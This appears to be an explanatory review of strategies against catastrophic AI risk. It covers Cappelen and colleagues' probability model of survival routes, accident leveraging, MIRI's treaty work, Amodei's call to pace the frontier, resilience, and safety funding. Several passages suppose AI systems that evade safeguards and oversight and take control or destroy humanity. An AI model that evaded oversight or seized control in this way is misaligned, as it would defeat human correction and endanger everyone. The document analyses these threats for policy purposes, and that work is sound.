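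A moratorium and much of the campaigning rely on a cultural plateau. This is hard to achieve because governments do not agree about the danger, powerful AI would be very profitable, and each competitor would keep its own rewards while everyone shared the risk. Cappelen and colleagues also require the ban to last for thousands of years, which no technology ban has done. A moratorium meant to buy time needs to last only until alignment works. This avoids much of that difficulty, but it depends on alignment research eventually succeeding.

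Alignment research covers the other two ways of surviving. On alignment itself, Cappelen and colleagues argue that companies will want AI workers that advance one firm's interests against others, and that such systems will conflict with some people from the start. Even a harmless system that ignored humanity would not end the danger, because developers would try again to build one they could use.

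Cappelen and colleagues' main objection to oversight is that small risks accumulate. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human reviewer or an off switch. If oversight had a constant 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure in 1,000 years would be 63%. If safeguards improved so that the annual risk halved every decade, the total risk would stay below 2% over any length of time. Cappelen and colleagues expect safeguards to improve less steadily than this, with new AI abilities sometimes outpacing them. They also expect developers to treat a good safety record as permission to build something more powerful.

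To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each way of surviving fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is about 6%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. They think the obstacles rule out a risk as low as one in 10,000, and they put it at 5% or more. In a later reply to critics, they accept that the method gives an upper bound, because people might survive in a way they have not listed, such as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones.

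The same method can be used to compare responses. One of their examples gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, for a total risk of 21.6%. Making a ban ten points more likely would cut the risk to 18.9%, while the same increase for alignment would cut it to 17.3%. Ten points reduce the risk more when a safeguard is already fairly reliable, because they remove a larger share of its remaining failures. But ten points may be much harder to gain for one safeguard than for another, and the calculation does not account for this.

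### When safety work makes a ban less likely

Preventing accidents could reduce support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the safeguard and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety advocates should prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban, a strategy they call "accident leveraging". They do not propose causing accidents, and they accept that preventing one is often right, because the accident would certainly do harm but might not lead to a ban.

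They expect an accident to lead to a ban only if AI clearly caused the accident and developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. The Hugging Face attack met the first condition. But OpenAI's next model did much better on tests designed after the attack, which made the problem look fixable. No bill that politicians have used the attack to justify has yet stopped anyone from training a more capable model.

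In a response to the paper, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that job losses might provoke a stronger reaction. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest over automation has usually only delayed new machines, and that angry workers in America would have little influence on Chinese policy. Gradual displacement is another problem for this strategy. Cappelen and colleagues report that another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, thinks dangers that accumulate slowly are especially hard to address. No single step greatly increases the risk, so there may never be an accident shocking enough to cause a ban.

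### Halt and explain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts a halt and public explanation first. MIRI (2025) calls the default outcome of the race to superintelligence "lethal" and believes stopping it will take international coordination. It has one team to alert the world and another to work on governance. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes how the governance team moved from broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the necessary compute, to drafting a treaty. By June 2026 the team had six new papers due at a machine learning conference, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

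In the illustrative model, this strategy makes sense for someone who thinks current research effort gives a very low chance of success, because a few more years would then make little difference and only a long halt would help. It offers much less if governments never agree to a halt.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) wants people to prepare for that failure while still working for a global pause. In his fallback plan, the companies most concerned about alignment stop together for as long as their lead over the others allows, and use the time for alignment research on systems close to superintelligence. Public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify compliance all help a global pause, while the fallback benefits from careful companies that are far ahead and have excellent alignment teams. He therefore objects to urging those companies to stop alone.

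Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company could pause conditionally. It would halt capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else paused. In the basic example, if moving staff doubled research effort for an extra year, the chance of success would rise from 39% to 50%, but only if no careless rival reached superintelligence during that year.

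### Align and slow down

Anthropic's leaders want to keep building AI while they work on alignment, and to slow down without stopping. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so a careful company can reduce it by taking part. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices to attract staff and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field.

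By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that investing in safety was enough. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In terms of the illustrative model, he wants more effort and somewhat more time, which makes sense if the problem is hard but can be solved within a few years.

His critics dispute that assumption. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it could not. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he believes an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures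 Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America was serious. He would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then slowly.

Amodei also wants to limit China's access to chips, which may conflict with persuading China to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply does not stop it. If the model is right, explaining the danger to Chinese officials could do more for a pause than export controls. But controls would still lengthen the lead that a careful developer could use for alignment research.

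Amodei's strategy also needs laws that bind his competitors. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft, would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his priorities, and Anthropic's future lobbying will be a good test of that promise.

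### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Besides stronger computer security, they favour protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of incidents and wider use of AI for defence. They oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because they think such restrictions would be hard to enforce as the technology spread and would leave society dependent on those companies, whose mistakes could affect everyone.

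Resilience addresses the fourth premise, that AI systems could succeed in taking control and people could not undo the result. It would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. If better defences could contain a fifth of alignment failures, they would add 12 points in the basic example.

But people cannot recover from extinction, and defences that stop today's agents might not stop a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restrictions therefore depends on their forecast that AI will change the world over decades. If AI research accelerates sharply, defenders may not have time to learn from smaller failures. A government unsure which forecast is right could strengthen its defences now and still prepare to verify a moratorium.

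### Money and people

Donors are spending much more on AI safety than they did a year ago, but there are no reliable figures for how much goes to each of the three responses. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Its estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. The largest entry for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is for catastrophic risks in general.

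Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and developing the field, which is the closest available figure for research. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme covers the safety of AI models as well as biological and computer security, so the grants do not all belong to one category. Manifund gives no total for campaigns or for work on a moratorium, and its figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

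Counts of people are even less complete. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes one independent research organisation's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts events in the field's history, not staff or money. It estimates that technical work makes up about 60% of recent events, while the share for foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

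Explanation is probably much cheaper than research, since ControlAI approached British lawmakers with about three policy advisers. This difference in cost could matter more than the number of points each response adds. Suppose that doubling research effort cost $500 million and added 24 points, while a $20 million campaign added 5. The campaign would add about five times as many points per dollar. But nobody has shown that a campaign can make an international pause 20 points more likely, or that doubling research funding would double useful research.
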